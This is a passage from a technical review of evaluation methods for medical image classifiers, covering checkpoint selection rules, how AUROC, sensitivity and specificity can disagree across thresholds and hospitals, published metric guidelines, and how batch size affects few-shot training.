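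The gaps overstate what any selection rule could recover, because the best test score in a run is partly luck that no validation rule can predict, especially among thousands of checkpoints. The 95th percentile also describes bad cases rather than typical ones.

Apicella and colleagues did not test AUROC or medical images. At least four of their tabular datasets concern health, including fetal heart monitoring and hepatitis C, but the published percentiles combine these with datasets on spam and bankruptcy. AUROC might stay flat less often than accuracy because it compares pairs of cases. With 70 positives and 70 negatives, accuracy is computed over 140 cases and AUROC over 4,900 pairs, so AUROC can change in much smaller steps.

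Stopping on validation loss can also end training too early. *Pyramid-level training with stain normalization for breast cancer lymph-node metastasis segmentation*, published in November 2026, describes a network that outlines cancer in lymph nodes. Its validation loss was lowest at epoch 7 and then stayed almost flat, while its Dice score rose to a peak of 0.9512 at epoch 28. Training stopped at epoch 35, after seven epochs without a better Dice score. The same rule applied to the loss would have stopped it at epoch 14.

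Orr, O'Hea and Wagner (2026), in *GoniOwl*, report a different problem with a network that checks whether a sample is in place at an X-ray facility. Its validation loss sometimes jumped 10- to 100-fold from one epoch to the next, while the AUROC stayed near 0.998. The training program also lowered the learning rate whenever the loss stopped improving, so the jumps made it lower the rate too soon, and the network ended up no better than always guessing the more common class. Monitoring AUROC instead solved this. When the monitored metric also controls the learning rate, it affects the training itself, so choosing a different checkpoint afterwards cannot undo the damage.

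### Four recipes on breast slides

In *Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions*, Hernandez, Herrera and colleagues (2026) compared several of these rules on BRACS, a dataset of 547 slides from 189 patients, in seven subtypes from normal tissue to invasive cancer. In 89 slides the most severe lesion is atypical, meaning between benign and malignant. They trained a classifier on embeddings from the frozen encoder Virchow2.

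Before the main study, they trained 15 models with each of four recipes. They had decided in advance to adopt the recipe with the lowest ranked probability score (RPS) on the validation slides, or the simplest one if several were within 0.005. RPS compares the predicted probabilities with the true subtype and gives a larger penalty to probability placed on subtypes further from it in severity.

| Recipe | Median epoch kept, counted from 0 | Validation RPS | Test RPS | AUROC for atypia, BRACS | AUROC for atypia, second hospital |
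|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on validation loss | 2 | 0.074 | 0.090 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Early stopping on validation AUROC for atypia | 9 | 0.087 | 0.099 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Fixed length, 20 epochs | 19 | 0.103 | 0.108 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Fixed length, 40 epochs | 39 | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss gave the best result on every measure. Its lead on validation RPS means little, because RPS and the loss both reward good probabilities. The test AUROCs are better evidence, since they depend only on how cases are ranked and were not used to choose the recipe. Selection by loss led by 0.02 in test AUROC on BRACS and by 0.04 at the second hospital.

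Those leads are small given how little data there is. The second hospital supplied 118 slides, only 15 of them atypical. When the team later changed how they prepared the images, the AUROC at that hospital fell from 0.75 to 0.65 for another encoder, UNI2. They compared the four recipes using only Virchow2 and the earlier image preparation, so their ranking might not hold for other encoders.

The AUROC rule was also limited by the small number of atypical slides. Each validation set held one seventh of the training patients, or roughly 63 slides, of which about ten were atypical. The rule depended on where those ten slides ranked, whereas the loss used the probabilities for all 63. An AUROC averaged over all seven subtypes might have been more stable.

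Longer training mainly harmed the predicted probabilities. Between the first recipe and the last, test RPS rose by about a third, while AUROC on BRACS fell by only 0.02, which fits the split between calibration and refinement. However, the later checkpoints ranked slides no better than the early ones, so using another rule to select a later checkpoint would not have improved the ranking. Berta and colleagues suggested this might happen in histopathology, although one encoder on one dataset is weak support.

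The choice hardly affected the study's own conclusions. Hernandez and colleagues repeated seven tests of how the classifier responds to inserted or deleted lesions, using the AUROC recipe and all four of their encoders. Each hypothesis held or failed as before.

### Selecting by F1

F1 depends on a threshold, or on which class receives the highest probability, so selecting by it can favor a checkpoint only because it classifies more cases as positive. Hernandez and colleagues found this on the official BRACS split. Stopping on validation F1 instead of validation loss raised the F1 for atypia by 0.15, but the AUROC did not clearly change (a gain of 0.03, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.08). The share of slides classified as atypical rose by ten percentage points. Under cross-validation, the gain in F1 disappeared. Stopping on F1 had mostly moved the operating point, which a team can do more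 directly by changing the threshold.

Lin and Grewal (2026), in *Deep Learning for Freezing of Gait Detection*, recommend F1 over AUROC for early stopping on imbalanced medical data. They used a wearable sensor to detect moments when people with Parkinson's disease suddenly cannot move their feet. Stopping on F1 gave an F1 of 0.55, compared with 0.37 when stopping on AUROC, and the AUROCs were almost equal (0.77 and 0.78).

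But the two versions also differed in their loss, class weights and sampling. The researchers estimate that the AUROC version gave freezing episodes about 60 times as much emphasis as normal walking, and the F1 version about 2.3 times. They attribute the AUROC version's many false alarms to this heavier emphasis, and those false alarms would lower F1 under any stopping rule. The AUROC run ended in about half the time, so it may also have stopped too soon. Separating the two causes would require a pair of runs that differed only in the stopping rule.

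### The case for each rule

Validation loss makes good use of a small validation set because it uses every patient's predicted probability and reflects changes too small to alter a decision. It also discourages overconfidence, which matters if doctors will see the model's probabilities. On Apicella and colleagues' tabular data, using the loss to decide when to stop training was usually safer than using the metric. The main weakness of the loss is that a few cases can dominate it. Even one mislabelled radiograph can do this, because a model that confidently gives the right answer is penalised as if it were confidently wrong.

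Selecting the checkpoint by the metric the paper will report is the most direct approach, and it usually did best or close to best in Apicella and colleagues' post-hoc comparisons. If that metric is AUROC, calibration also doesn't affect the choice. However, the approach needs enough positive cases. In *Domain-Adaptive Transfer Learning for HPV Lesion Classification in Whole Slide Images* (June 2026), the validation sets had only 22 to 32 positives each, and AUROC varied so much between epochs that the researchers advise caution in using it to choose a checkpoint.

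Keeping the last checkpoint after a fixed number of epochs requires no validation labels, which suits the few-shot runs of Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues. It also avoids selecting a checkpoint because its validation score was high by chance. If 50 checkpoints were equally good and their validation AUROCs varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.02, the highest score would overstate that checkpoint's true AUROC by about 0.045. Neighboring checkpoints are similar, so the real effect is smaller.

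The last checkpoint is a safer choice if the learning rate falls almost to zero by the end, because the final epochs then change the weights very little. But this requires choosing the training length in advance, and neither of the fixed lengths on the breast slides did better than selecting the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. Luo and colleagues combine the two approaches in *nnMIL*, keeping the latest weights but using the validation score to decide when to stop.

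For a benchmark that reports AUROC and has many positive validation cases, the best-supported choice is to train for all planned epochs and keep the checkpoint with the highest validation AUROC. This recommendation extrapolates from results for other metrics, since no large study has tested it on medical images. With fewer positives, validation loss is the safer criterion. A team without enough compute for full runs could use validation loss for early stopping, with a long patience, and then choose among the saved checkpoints by validation AUROC. Apicella and colleagues suggest studying such combinations but did not test any.

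### What a paper has to state

Reporting only "early stopping on the validation set" does not give another team enough detail to repeat the checkpoint choice. *Reproduction study using public data* describes a 2019 attempt to repeat a well-known result on diabetic eye disease. The original study ended training when the validation AUROC reached its peak. Since a peak can be recognized only afterward, the second team let training continue for a set number of epochs to avoid stopping at a temporary peak.

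Class weights are easy to overlook, but they can change which checkpoint has the lowest validation loss. Many programs apply them to the training loss, and a reader cannot tell whether the validation loss includes them too. If each patient with the disease counts twice in the six-patient example, the weighted average loss is 0.591 for A and 0.515 for B, so B has the lower loss instead of A.

A repeatable description, which the Delphi panel's checklist narrowly failed to require even in part, would cover these points:

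- **Measure:** the exact loss or metric, with any class weights, and how the authors averaged it over classes.
- **Validation cases:** how many there were, how many were positive, and how often the program checked them.
- **Length:** the maximum number of epochs, any minimum, the patience, and the smallest change that counted as an improvement.
- **Learning rate:** whether the same measure also controlled it.
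- **Ties:** which checkpoint the authors kept when several had the same score.
- **Weights:** whether they tested the best checkpoint or the last one.
- **Rescaling:** whether they fitted a temperature before comparing checkpoints, and on which cases.
- **Exceptions:** any model or dataset that followed a different rule.

Ties are common with small validation sets, which allow only a limited number of AUROC values. *Geometry as a Missing Axis of Representation Quality* (2025) selects checkpoints by validation AUROC for two classes and by macro-F1 for more, and breaks ties with three further measures in a fixed order.

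*TopoHyperClinicalGraph* (2026), a study of cancer survival, also discloses an exception. The researchers chose most image models by their best validation score but used the final weights, from epoch 20, for one group of patients with head and neck cancer. They had no separate test set and warn that their scores describe "internal validation with model selection, not untouched test performance".

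## Whether AUROC, sensitivity and specificity agree

A team that keeps the checkpoint with the highest validation AUROC still has to choose a threshold before a doctor can use the model, so papers often report sensitivity and specificity next to AUROC. The three metrics agree on which of two models is better if one model's ROC curve lies above the other's everywhere and the researchers compare both models at the same sensitivity or the same specificity. They can disagree if the curves cross, if the models use different kinds of threshold, or if a threshold chosen at one hospital doesn't suit another.

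### Two models with the same AUROC

AUROC is the average of the sensitivities that a model reaches at every specificity from 0 to 1:

AUROC = ∫₀¹ sensitivity(u) du, where u = 1 − specificity

AUROC is the average sensitivity across all specificities, weighted equally. Half of the weight therefore falls on specificities below 0.5, where the model would raise a false alarm for more than half of the patients without the disease. A reported sensitivity and specificity describe a single point on the ROC curve.

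Take two invented models, Narrow and Wide. Both give patients without the disease normally distributed scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For patients with the disease, Narrow's scores have a mean of 1.47 and a standard deviation of 1, and Wide's have a mean of 2.32 and a standard deviation of 2. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for patients with the disease, t is the threshold and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

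AUROC = Φ( μ / √(1 + σ²) )

specificity = Φ(t), sensitivity = Φ( (μ − t) / σ )

Both models have an AUROC of 0.85, but their sensitivities differ at most specificities.

| Specificity | Narrow's sensitivity | Wide's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.88 |

The curves cross at a specificity of 0.73 and a sensitivity of 0.80. Wide gives some sick patients very high scores, so it can find them with few false alarms. It also gives more sick patients very low scores, and finding those takes a threshold so low that many healthy patients exceed it too.

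Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, of whom 50 have the disease. At a specificity of 0.90, each model produces 95 false alarms, but Wide detects 35 of the 50 cases and Narrow detects 29. If the clinic instead needs to detect 95% of cases, Narrow produces about 540 false alarms and Wide about 790, and the AUROC doesn't show either difference.

### Four ways to set the threshold

Most software uses a threshold of 0.5 by default. For well-calibrated probabilities, this is the right choice only if missing a sick patient does as much harm as a false alarm. A threshold of 0.5 can also make a good model look useless when a disease is rare. If 5% of patients have the disease and a team converts Narrow's scores into perfectly calibrated probabilities, very few patients reach 0.5, and the sensitivity is only 0.10.

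Another common rule is to choose the threshold that gives the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity on the validation set. Subtracting 1 from this sum gives the Youden index. The rule is convenient because it needs no medical judgment, but it weights sensitivity and specificity equally whatever the disease.

A team can also choose each model's threshold to reach a fixed target on the validation set, such as a sensitivity of 0.90. The models then differ mainly in specificity, which makes them easier to compare.

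| Rule | Narrow: sensitivity, specificity | Wide: sensitivity, specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Default of 0.5, with calibrated probabilities and 5% prevalence | 0.10, 0.997 | 0.42, 0.997 |
| Highest sum | 0.77, 0.77 | 0.70, 0.90 |
| Target sensitivity of 0.90 | 0.90, 0.57 | 0.90, 0.40 |

Wide is clearly better under the default threshold rule, but Narrow is clearly better under the target rule, so the choice of rule can decide which of two models with equal AUROCs ranks higher.

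The fourth way is to search for the highest sum on the test set. With unlimited patients this would give the same threshold as a search on validation data, but with few it picks a threshold that happens to suit those patients. If a model's scores were random, its balanced accuracy on new patients would be 0.50 at any threshold. But on a test set of 10 patients with the disease and 10 without, the best threshold would give 0.62 on average, and with 100 patients in each group it would still give 0.54. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* found the same kind of inflation on real data.

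Readers usually cannot rank pairs of sensitivity and specificity measured at different operating points. Suppose one paper reports a sensitivity and specificity of 0.77 each for Narrow, and another reports 0.57 and 0.90 for the same model. A reader who sees only the numbers could take them for two models, one more sensitive and the other more specific. One pair is clearly better only if it is at least as high on both measures and higher on one. Otherwise, the reader needs the full ROC curves or a judgment of how many false alarms are worth accepting to find one more patient.

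A target sensitivity avoids most of this problem, but the model's sensitivity on new patients will not match the target exactly. If the validation set has 50 patients with the disease and the threshold is set for a sensitivity of 0.90, the true sensitivity varies with a standard deviation of about 0.04. Papers that use a target therefore need to report both sensitivity and specificity on the test set.

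### Agreement among heart models

Al-Masud, Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff (2025), in *Benchmarking ECG FMs*, tested whether a clinical measure would rank models differently from AUROC. They compared eight foundation models for electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, on 26 tasks. They mainly measured classification by the AUROC averaged over all labels. In an additional analysis of the models fine-tuned on PTB-XL, a public ECG collection, they set a separate threshold for each of 71 labels so that every model had a sensitivity of 0.8. They then averaged the specificities and the F1 scores over the labels.

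The models ranked in the same order by specificity as by AUROC. Their AUROCs on this dataset ranged from 0.889 to 0.949, and the order matched even for MERL and ECG-FM, whose AUROCs were only 0.002 apart. This is encouraging for benchmarks that report only AUROC.

However, a sensitivity of 0.8 is an undemanding test. The curves of Narrow and Wide cross almost exactly there, with specificities of 0.73 and 0.74, so the same analysis would seem to confirm that they are equally good. At a sensitivity of 0.95, their specificities are 0.43 and 0.17. Averaging over 71 labels can also hide crossings, since a model may do better at high sensitivity on one label and worse on another. Al-Masud and colleagues call the analysis exploratory, and it covers one dataset and one operating point.

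They also seem to have set the thresholds on the test recordings, since every model reached the target. This compares the curves fairly because all the models are treated the same way, but the resulting specificities may be better than a hospital would get from a threshold chosen in advance.

The F1 ranking was similar but not identical. With sensitivity fixed, F1 depends only on precision, which depends on how common the condition is. For a condition that affects 1% of patients, a fall in specificity from 0.99 to 0.98 lowers F1 from 0.57 to 0.42, while a fall from 0.80 to 0.79 lowers it only from 0.074 to 0.071. Both falls have the same effect on average specificity, so a model can rank first on average specificity but lower on F1. Al-Masud and colleagues give more weight to specificity because the conditions' frequencies in PTB-XL differ from those in the general population.

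### High AUROC at an unsuitable threshold

Language models that read images often answer a medical question with "yes" or "no", which hides the threshold. Wienholt, Hauke and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Pass Decision Scores Enable Rapid Classification with Adjustable Thresholds*, recovered a score from the probabilities that such a model gives to the two words:

score = p(yes) / ( p(yes) + p(no) )

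Always choosing the more likely answer is the same as using a threshold of 0.5. The team tested MedGemma-27B, a medical model of this kind, on CheXpert, a public collection of chest radiographs. They chose new thresholds that maximized the sum of sensitivity and specificity on validation images, then measured the results on separate test images.

| Question | Sensitivity and specificity at 0.5 | New threshold | Sensitivity and specificity at the new threshold |
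|---|---|---|---|
| No finding (a normal radiograph) | 0.0, 1.0 | 0.005 | 0.945, 0.696 |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | 0.700, 0.900 | 0.072 | 0.850, 0.792 |
| Support devices (such as tubes) | 0.994, 0.108 | 0.899 | 0.740, 0.819 |

The AUROC for normal radiographs was 0.921, but the model identified none of them at the default threshold because it scored every one below 0.5. Both results are correct. The AUROC describes how well the model's scores separate normal radiographs from the rest, while the sensitivity describes what a doctor would get from its yes-or-no answers. The best threshold was below 0.5 for 11 of the 13 labels but not for the other two, so no single correction would have suited them all.

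The new thresholds are not obviously right for a clinic either. A positive answer to the first question means the radiograph is normal, so at a specificity of 0.696 the model would call about 30% of abnormal radiographs normal. This could be dangerous if nobody looked at them again. For pleural effusion, the model detects 15 more of every 100 effusions at the new threshold, but raises 11 more false alarms per 100 patients without one. Whether that is an improvement depends on what happens to those patients next.

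For these models, the AUROC depends on how researchers extract a score. The same model's average AUROC over the CheXpert labels was 0.819 with the formula above, 0.777 with the probability of "yes" alone, and 0.743 when the team asked the model to write down a probability. On two of the other datasets, the probability of "yes" alone did slightly better than the formula. Researchers who compare language models by AUROC therefore have to report which score they used.

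Training settings can also move the operating point. In *Hyperparameter Optimization and Reproducibility in Deep Learning Model Training*, Afzaal, Su and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model 23 times on pathology images and their captions. Without further training, they tested it on PatchCamelyon, a set of small images of lymph nodes with or without cancer. The model compared each image with written descriptions of the two classes and chose the class that matched more closely. This rule also has a hidden threshold, since the answer changes when the difference between the two similarities crosses zero.

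In four of the runs, the team varied mainly how much of each training image a random crop had to keep.

| Smallest share of the image kept | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50.3% | 0.826 | 0.180 |
| 80% | 47.5% | 0.480 | 0.470 |
| 70% | 57.7% | 0.913 | 0.242 |
| 60% | 59.8% | 0.327 | 0.871 |

The last two runs have similar accuracy but almost opposite errors. Another run, which calculated the loss differently across graphics cards, had an accuracy of 59.7%, with a sensitivity of 0.934 and a specificity of 0.260. Choosing among the five runs by sensitivity would select that one, while choosing by specificity would select the run with the 60% crop.

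Afzaal and colleagues report no AUROC, so we can't tell from these numbers which run separates the images best. If the scores in both groups were normally distributed with equal spread, the AUROC would be about 0.73 for the run with a sensitivity of 0.934 and about 0.69 for the run with the 60% crop. With unequal spreads, as in Wide, the order could be reversed.

The missing AUROC also weakens one of the study's explanations. The team attributes sensitivities of 0.015 or less in three runs with lower learning rates to underfitting. But specificity in these runs was about 0.99, so a shifted threshold could also explain the results. Another run, with a learning rate ten times lower than one of these three, had a sensitivity of 0.268 and a higher accuracy, which is hard to explain by underfitting alone.

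### The same threshold at another hospital

A threshold chosen in cross-validation can fail on new data. Hernandez and colleagues set one for triage, in which the model would rule out some benign breast slides and a pathologist would read the rest. In cross-validation on BRACS, they chose the threshold so that at least 94% of the slides with atypical or malignant lesions scored above it. Specificity was between 0.48 and 0.53 for the four encoders, so the model could rule out about half of the benign slides.

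At a second hospital, the same threshold kept its sensitivity, but specificity fell to between 0.00 and 0.07, a drop that monitoring sensitivity alone would have missed. The best encoder ruled out only three or four of that hospital's 50 benign slides. On HISTAI, a public collection from another country, specificity fell from 0.50 to 0.22 for the one encoder tested.

The main AUROC, averaged over the benign, atypical and malignant classes, also did little to reveal the problem. It was 0.86 to 0.88 on BRACS and 0.82 to 0.86 at the second hospital.

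The scores of benign slides moved towards those of the lesions by 0.41 to 0.97 standard deviations. A new threshold would have corrected an equal rise in all scores, which leaves every AUROC unchanged, but it could not correct this shift. The AUROC for benign against atypical slides was 0.45 to 0.60, compared with the 0.77 to 0.83 expected from the BRACS results after adjusting for the second hospital's mix of cases. The team could have detected the failure with AUROC only by calculating it for that pair of classes. The failure was not apparent in the average AUROC because the model could still recognize malignant slides.

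This also explains why choosing a new threshold on 100 of the hospital's own slides did not restore the original performance. Only 18 slides were left for each test, so the estimate is rough even after 200 random draws. The cause seems to be how each hospital makes its digital slides. A simple classifier identified which of the two sources a small patch of tissue came from with an AUROC of 1.00, even when the patch showed only fat. Adjusting the encoders' outputs to remove these differences raised specificity by only 0.02 to 0.05 for three of the four encoders.

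A benchmark should report AUROC for the distinctions doctors care about, and should test at least one threshold from the development data, unchanged, on an external test set. A better threshold fixed MedGemma's problem with normal radiographs but not the breast model's problem, and a single AUROC or a single sensitivity-specificity pair cannot distinguish these cases.

### What the metric guides recommend

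In *Advancing standards in biomedical image analysis validation*, Reinke, Tizabi and Maier-Hein (2025) write that most new medical AI methods never reach clinical use, largely because of poor validation. Two detailed guides are meant to help researchers choose better metrics.

*Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) presents the consensus of 73 experts on biomedical images. Researchers first describe their task in a "problem fingerprint", which records, for example, how common each class is and whether some mistakes are worse than others. A flowchart then leads them to suitable measures. For classifying whole images, the guide always recommends a measure that covers many thresholds, by default AUROC. If the model also makes decisions, researchers add measures that depend on a threshold and normally report the full confusion matrix. They also add a measure of calibration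 if the task requires it.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) has a narrower scope, covering only models that estimate a patient's probability of having or developing a condition. It assesses 32 measures and recommends reporting AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, and a plot of the predicted probabilities in patients with and without the condition. The version in *The Lancet Digital Health*, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), keeps all four recommendations. Sensitivity and specificity are optional additions.

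Net benefit puts missed patients and false alarms on one scale. For n patients and a decision threshold t,

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

Choosing the threshold is a medical judgment. A doctor who would operate at a 10% probability of cancer accepts up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one, so each false positive counts one ninth as much as a true positive.

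Van Calster and colleagues calculate net benefit for ADNEX, a model that predicts whether an ovarian tumor is malignant. Among 894 women, 434 had a malignant tumor. At a threshold of 10%, the model correctly flagged 414 of them and wrongly flagged 164 women with benign tumors, for a net benefit of 0.44. Giving every woman the more extensive operation intended for cancer would have had a net benefit of 0.43. ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91, but its net benefit was only slightly higher than that of operating on everyone, because almost half of the women had cancer and the threshold weights a missed cancer far more heavily than an unnecessary operation.

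Net benefit can also separate Narrow from Wide. Suppose 20% of patients have the disease and each model uses its best threshold. If a true positive is worth nine false positives, Narrow has a net benefit of 0.142 and Wide 0.137. If a true positive is worth only one false positive, Narrow has 0.046 and Wide 0.095.

The two guides agree on AUROC and differ on much of the rest.

| Measure | Maier-Hein and colleagues | Van Calster and colleagues |
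|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity | Among the options when the model makes decisions | Optional description |
| F1 | Among the options when the model makes decisions | Advise against it |
| Area under the precision-recall curve, or its close relative average precision | An alternative to AUROC for some datasets | Advise against it |
| Calibration | When the task calls for it | Essential, above all on external data |
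| Net benefit | Available | Essential, unless another measure of utility replaces it |

The two guides disagree even though at least five people, including Van Calster and Gary Collins, worked on both. *Metrics Reloaded* is also meant for researchers who classify cells under a microscope, where there may be no patient or treatment decision, whereas Van Calster and colleagues assume that somebody will act on the prediction.

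They object to measures such as accuracy and F1 because a model with wrong probabilities can score better than one with the right ones. ADNEX, for example, underestimated risk, and 23% more women had cancer than it predicted. When the team corrected the probabilities, calibration improved and the AUROC stayed the same, but accuracy and F1 at the 10% threshold got much worse because more women with benign tumors now had a predicted risk above 10%. A benchmark that used accuracy at that threshold would have ranked the uncorrected version higher.

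The guides also differ on target sensitivities. An earlier catalogue of metric problems, *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021), suggests reading the specificity off the ROC curve at the sensitivity an application requires, such as 0.9. Van Calster and colleagues reply that such a target has no basis in decision theory, because its consequences depend on how common the disease is. At a sensitivity of 0.90, Narrow raises nine false alarms for each sick patient it finds if 5% of patients have the disease, and fewer than one if 40% do. Van Calster and colleagues similarly reject the Youden index because it ignores the harm of each kind of mistake.

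This argument is strong for models in use but harder to apply to a benchmark. Net benefit needs a specific decision and a range of reasonable thresholds, and nobody has agreed on these for all 71 labels in PTB-XL. With a shared target sensitivity, readers can at least compare every model at a similar operating point, and several targets would show where ROC curves cross. Net benefit is the better measure when a benchmark concerns one decision, such as whether to operate on an ovarian tumor.

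Both guides recommend that papers show uncertainty. Van Calster and colleagues ask for confidence intervals on every measure except clinical utility, where statisticians still dispute whether intervals are useful. They cite early advice to test on at least 100 to 200 patients in the smaller group, whether that is patients with the condition or those without it. Sensitivity is calculated only from positive cases, so a precise estimate needs many of them. If a model finds 45 of 50 sick patients, its sensitivity is 0.90, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.79 to 0.96. Maier-Hein and colleagues advise against presenting a ranking as a plain table of scores because it hides how easily the order could change.

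When comparing two models, the most useful interval is the one for the difference in their performance on the same patients. Al-Masud and colleagues resampled their test sets 1,000 times and counted two models as tied unless the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero. Other teams could apply the same method to specificity at a fixed sensitivity, using the validation set to choose each model's threshold.

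## How batch size affects few-shot training

In a few-shot run, batch size matters mainly because it determines how many updates the model gets. Most recipes fix the number of epochs, and with a small support set an epoch may contain only one update. Models trained with smaller batches have often scored higher at a fixed number of epochs, but they also had more updates. When researchers kept the number of updates constant, larger batches did at least as well, although none of those experiments used a few-shot medical task.

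### Counting the updates

For N training images and a batch size of B,

updates = epochs × (N / B, rounded up)

Two classes with eight shots each give 16 images. Over 50 epochs, the batch size has this effect:

| Batch size | Updates per epoch | Updates in 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 800 |
| 4 | 4 | 200 |
| 16 | 1 | 50 |
| 32 | 1 or 0 | 50 or 0 |

A training set of 16 images cannot fill a batch of 32. Most software trains on the incomplete batch by default, but if the team has set it to drop incomplete batches, the model never trains.

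Training on 10,000 images for 50 epochs with a batch size of 32 takes about 15,650 updates. With only 16 images, the same settings produce 50 updates, about 300 times fewer. Learning-rate schedules can then fail too. Wu and Papież's schedule first reduces the learning rate after 200 updates, so a 50-update run would end before the first reduction.

With a fixed batch size and number of epochs, the number of updates also grows with the number of shots, which mixes the effect of extra images with that of extra updates, as in the SonoBase comparison. *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* (Mrabah, Ben Ayed and Granger, 2026) adapted CLIP, a general vision-language model, with between 1 and 16 examples per class, always using a batch size of 64 and 30 epochs. On UCF101, which has 101 classes of human action, one shot gives 60 updates and 16 shots give 780.

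*Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) avoids this problem by using 600 updates for every training-set size. The researchers adapted a model from hospital ultrasound machines to a cheap handheld probe. Without adaptation, its measurements differed from the hospital record by an average of 17.06 mm. Training on two images significantly increased the error, but from four images upward the error fell steadily as the training set grew. Longer training cannot explain that trend. But the gains were small, and no training-set size gave a significant improvement over the original model on the 18 test patients.

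### Gradient noise in a small support set

Each update follows the gradient, which describes how the loss changes as each weight changes. The computer averages the gradient over the batch, so the result depends on which cases the batch contains. If it draws B of N cases without replacement, the variance of this average for one weight is

variance = (σ²/B) × (N − B)/(N − 1)

where σ² is the variance of the gradient among the N individual cases. The table gives the result as a multiple of σ².

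| Batch size | 16 training cases | 10,000 training cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 0.200 | 0.250 |
| 8 | 0.067 | 0.125 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.062 |

A batch of 8 drawn from 16 cases gives a gradient estimate about as noisy as a batch of 15 drawn from 10,000. Using the whole support set as the batch removes this sampling noise, though random changes to the images can still add some noise.

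A full batch gives the exact gradient for the 16 training patients, but a different 16 would give a different gradient, and no batch size can remove this sampling error. Some researchers want noise between batches because it may reduce overfitting.

### Rescaling the learning rate

Teams that change the batch size often change the learning rate too. *Revisiting Small Batch Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Masters and Luschi, 2018) describes two common rules for doing this with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), an optimizer that subtracts the learning rate times the gradient from each weight.

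The linear rule multiplies the learning rate by the same factor as the batch size. Increasing the batch size from 4 to 16 would raise a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ to 4 × 10⁻⁴. One update with the larger batch then moves the weights about as far as four updates with the smaller batch, if the gradient changes little over those four updates.

The square-root rule would raise the rate only to 2 × 10⁻⁴. The rule is meant to keep the noise in each update constant, but it holds only when the batch is a tiny part of the dataset. In a support set of 16, doubling the batch size from 4 to 8 cuts the gradient variance by a factor of three instead of two, so the rate would have to rise by √3 instead of √2. A batch of 16 is the whole support set, so its updates have no sampling noise and no learning rate can keep the noise constant.

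Adam behaves differently because it divides each gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. If a weight's gradient has a steady mean g and a variance s² between batches, Adam moves the weight on average by about

η × g / √(g² + s²)

per update. Suppose g is 1 and σ is 4 in a support set of 16. The average movement per update is 0.24η at a batch size of 1, 0.49η at 4 and η at 16. Over 50 epochs this adds up to about 194η, 98η and 50η. Each fourfold increase in batch size halves the total, so doubling the learning rate would restore it, as the square-root rule suggests.

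In *Beware of the Batch Size*, Lee and Lee (2026) fine-tuned a language model on math problems and searched for the best learning rate at each batch size. The best rate first rose with batch size and then fell, so neither rule would have given the best rate at every batch size, although this result comes from a single random seed.

The optimizer can matter even more than the batch size. Mrabah and colleagues found that, at the same learning rate, CLIP learned well with SGD and collapsed with Adam. On three datasets, with one example per class and the whole support set as one batch, Adam's first update was 82 to 213 times as large as SGD's. In a test on six datasets, they lowered Adam's learning rate until its first update matched SGD's in size, and its average accuracy rose from 14.51% to 76.03%, compared with 74.93% for SGD. A few-shot benchmark that copies Adam's learning rate from another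 optimizer's recipe could therefore greatly underestimate a good model's accuracy.

### Batch normalization and missing classes

Many convolutional networks contain batch normalization, which rescales each feature using its mean and standard deviation within the batch:

new x = (x − batch mean) / batch standard deviation

In a layer with one value per feature for each image, batch normalization with a batch of one makes every normalized value zero, because each value equals the batch mean. With two images, the normalized values for each feature are +1 and −1, whether the original values differ by a little or a lot. Convolutional layers are less affected because each image has many values per feature, one for each position.

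After training, a network with batch normalization normally uses averages stored during training instead of batch statistics. If the batches were tiny, these averages may differ substantially from the statistics used in training. Teams can avoid the problem by freezing the stored averages, as linear probing normally does, or by using a network that normalizes each image separately, as most vision transformers do.

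Small batches may also lack a class. If 2 of 16 cases are positive, a batch of four has no positives with probability

C(14, 4) / C(16, 4) = 1,001 / 1,820 = 55%

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases from n. With eight positives and eight negatives, the figure is only 4%. Updates without positives push the model towards calling every patient healthy, and the next batch with a positive has to undo this.

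Class weights can lose their effect in small batches. In PyTorch, the standard weighted cross-entropy divides the loss by the sum of the weights in the batch. Suppose a training set has two positives and 14 negatives, and each positive is weighted seven times as much as a negative. In a full batch, the positives supply half of the total weight. In batches of four they supply about 32% on average, and at a batch size of one only 12.5%, because each example's weight cancels out. Changing only the batch size may therefore change the loss as well.

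### A five-point drop at larger batch sizes

In *MultiModal Fine-tuning with Synthetic Captions*, Enomoto and Yamaguchi (2026) fine-tuned a version of CLIP on 12 datasets of mostly everyday images, with captions written by a language model. Small batches apparently did better. Average accuracy fell from 81.81% at a batch size of 64 to 80.15% at 128, 78.63% at 256 and 77.04% at 512.

Every run used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and lasted 50 epochs, so the smallest batch size gave about eight times as many updates as the largest.

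| Dataset | Training images | Updates at 64 and 512 | Accuracy at 64 and 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 1,020 | 800 and 100 | 82.88% and 75.14% |
| Aircraft | 3,334 | 2,650 and 350 | 39.62% and 28.82% |
| CIFAR-100 | 45,000 | 35,200 and 4,400 | 82.42% and 79.52% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45,000 | 35,200 and 4,400 | 96.44% and 94.91% |

The two smaller datasets in the table lost much more accuracy than the two larger ones. Too few updates could explain this gap, though the datasets also differ in difficulty.

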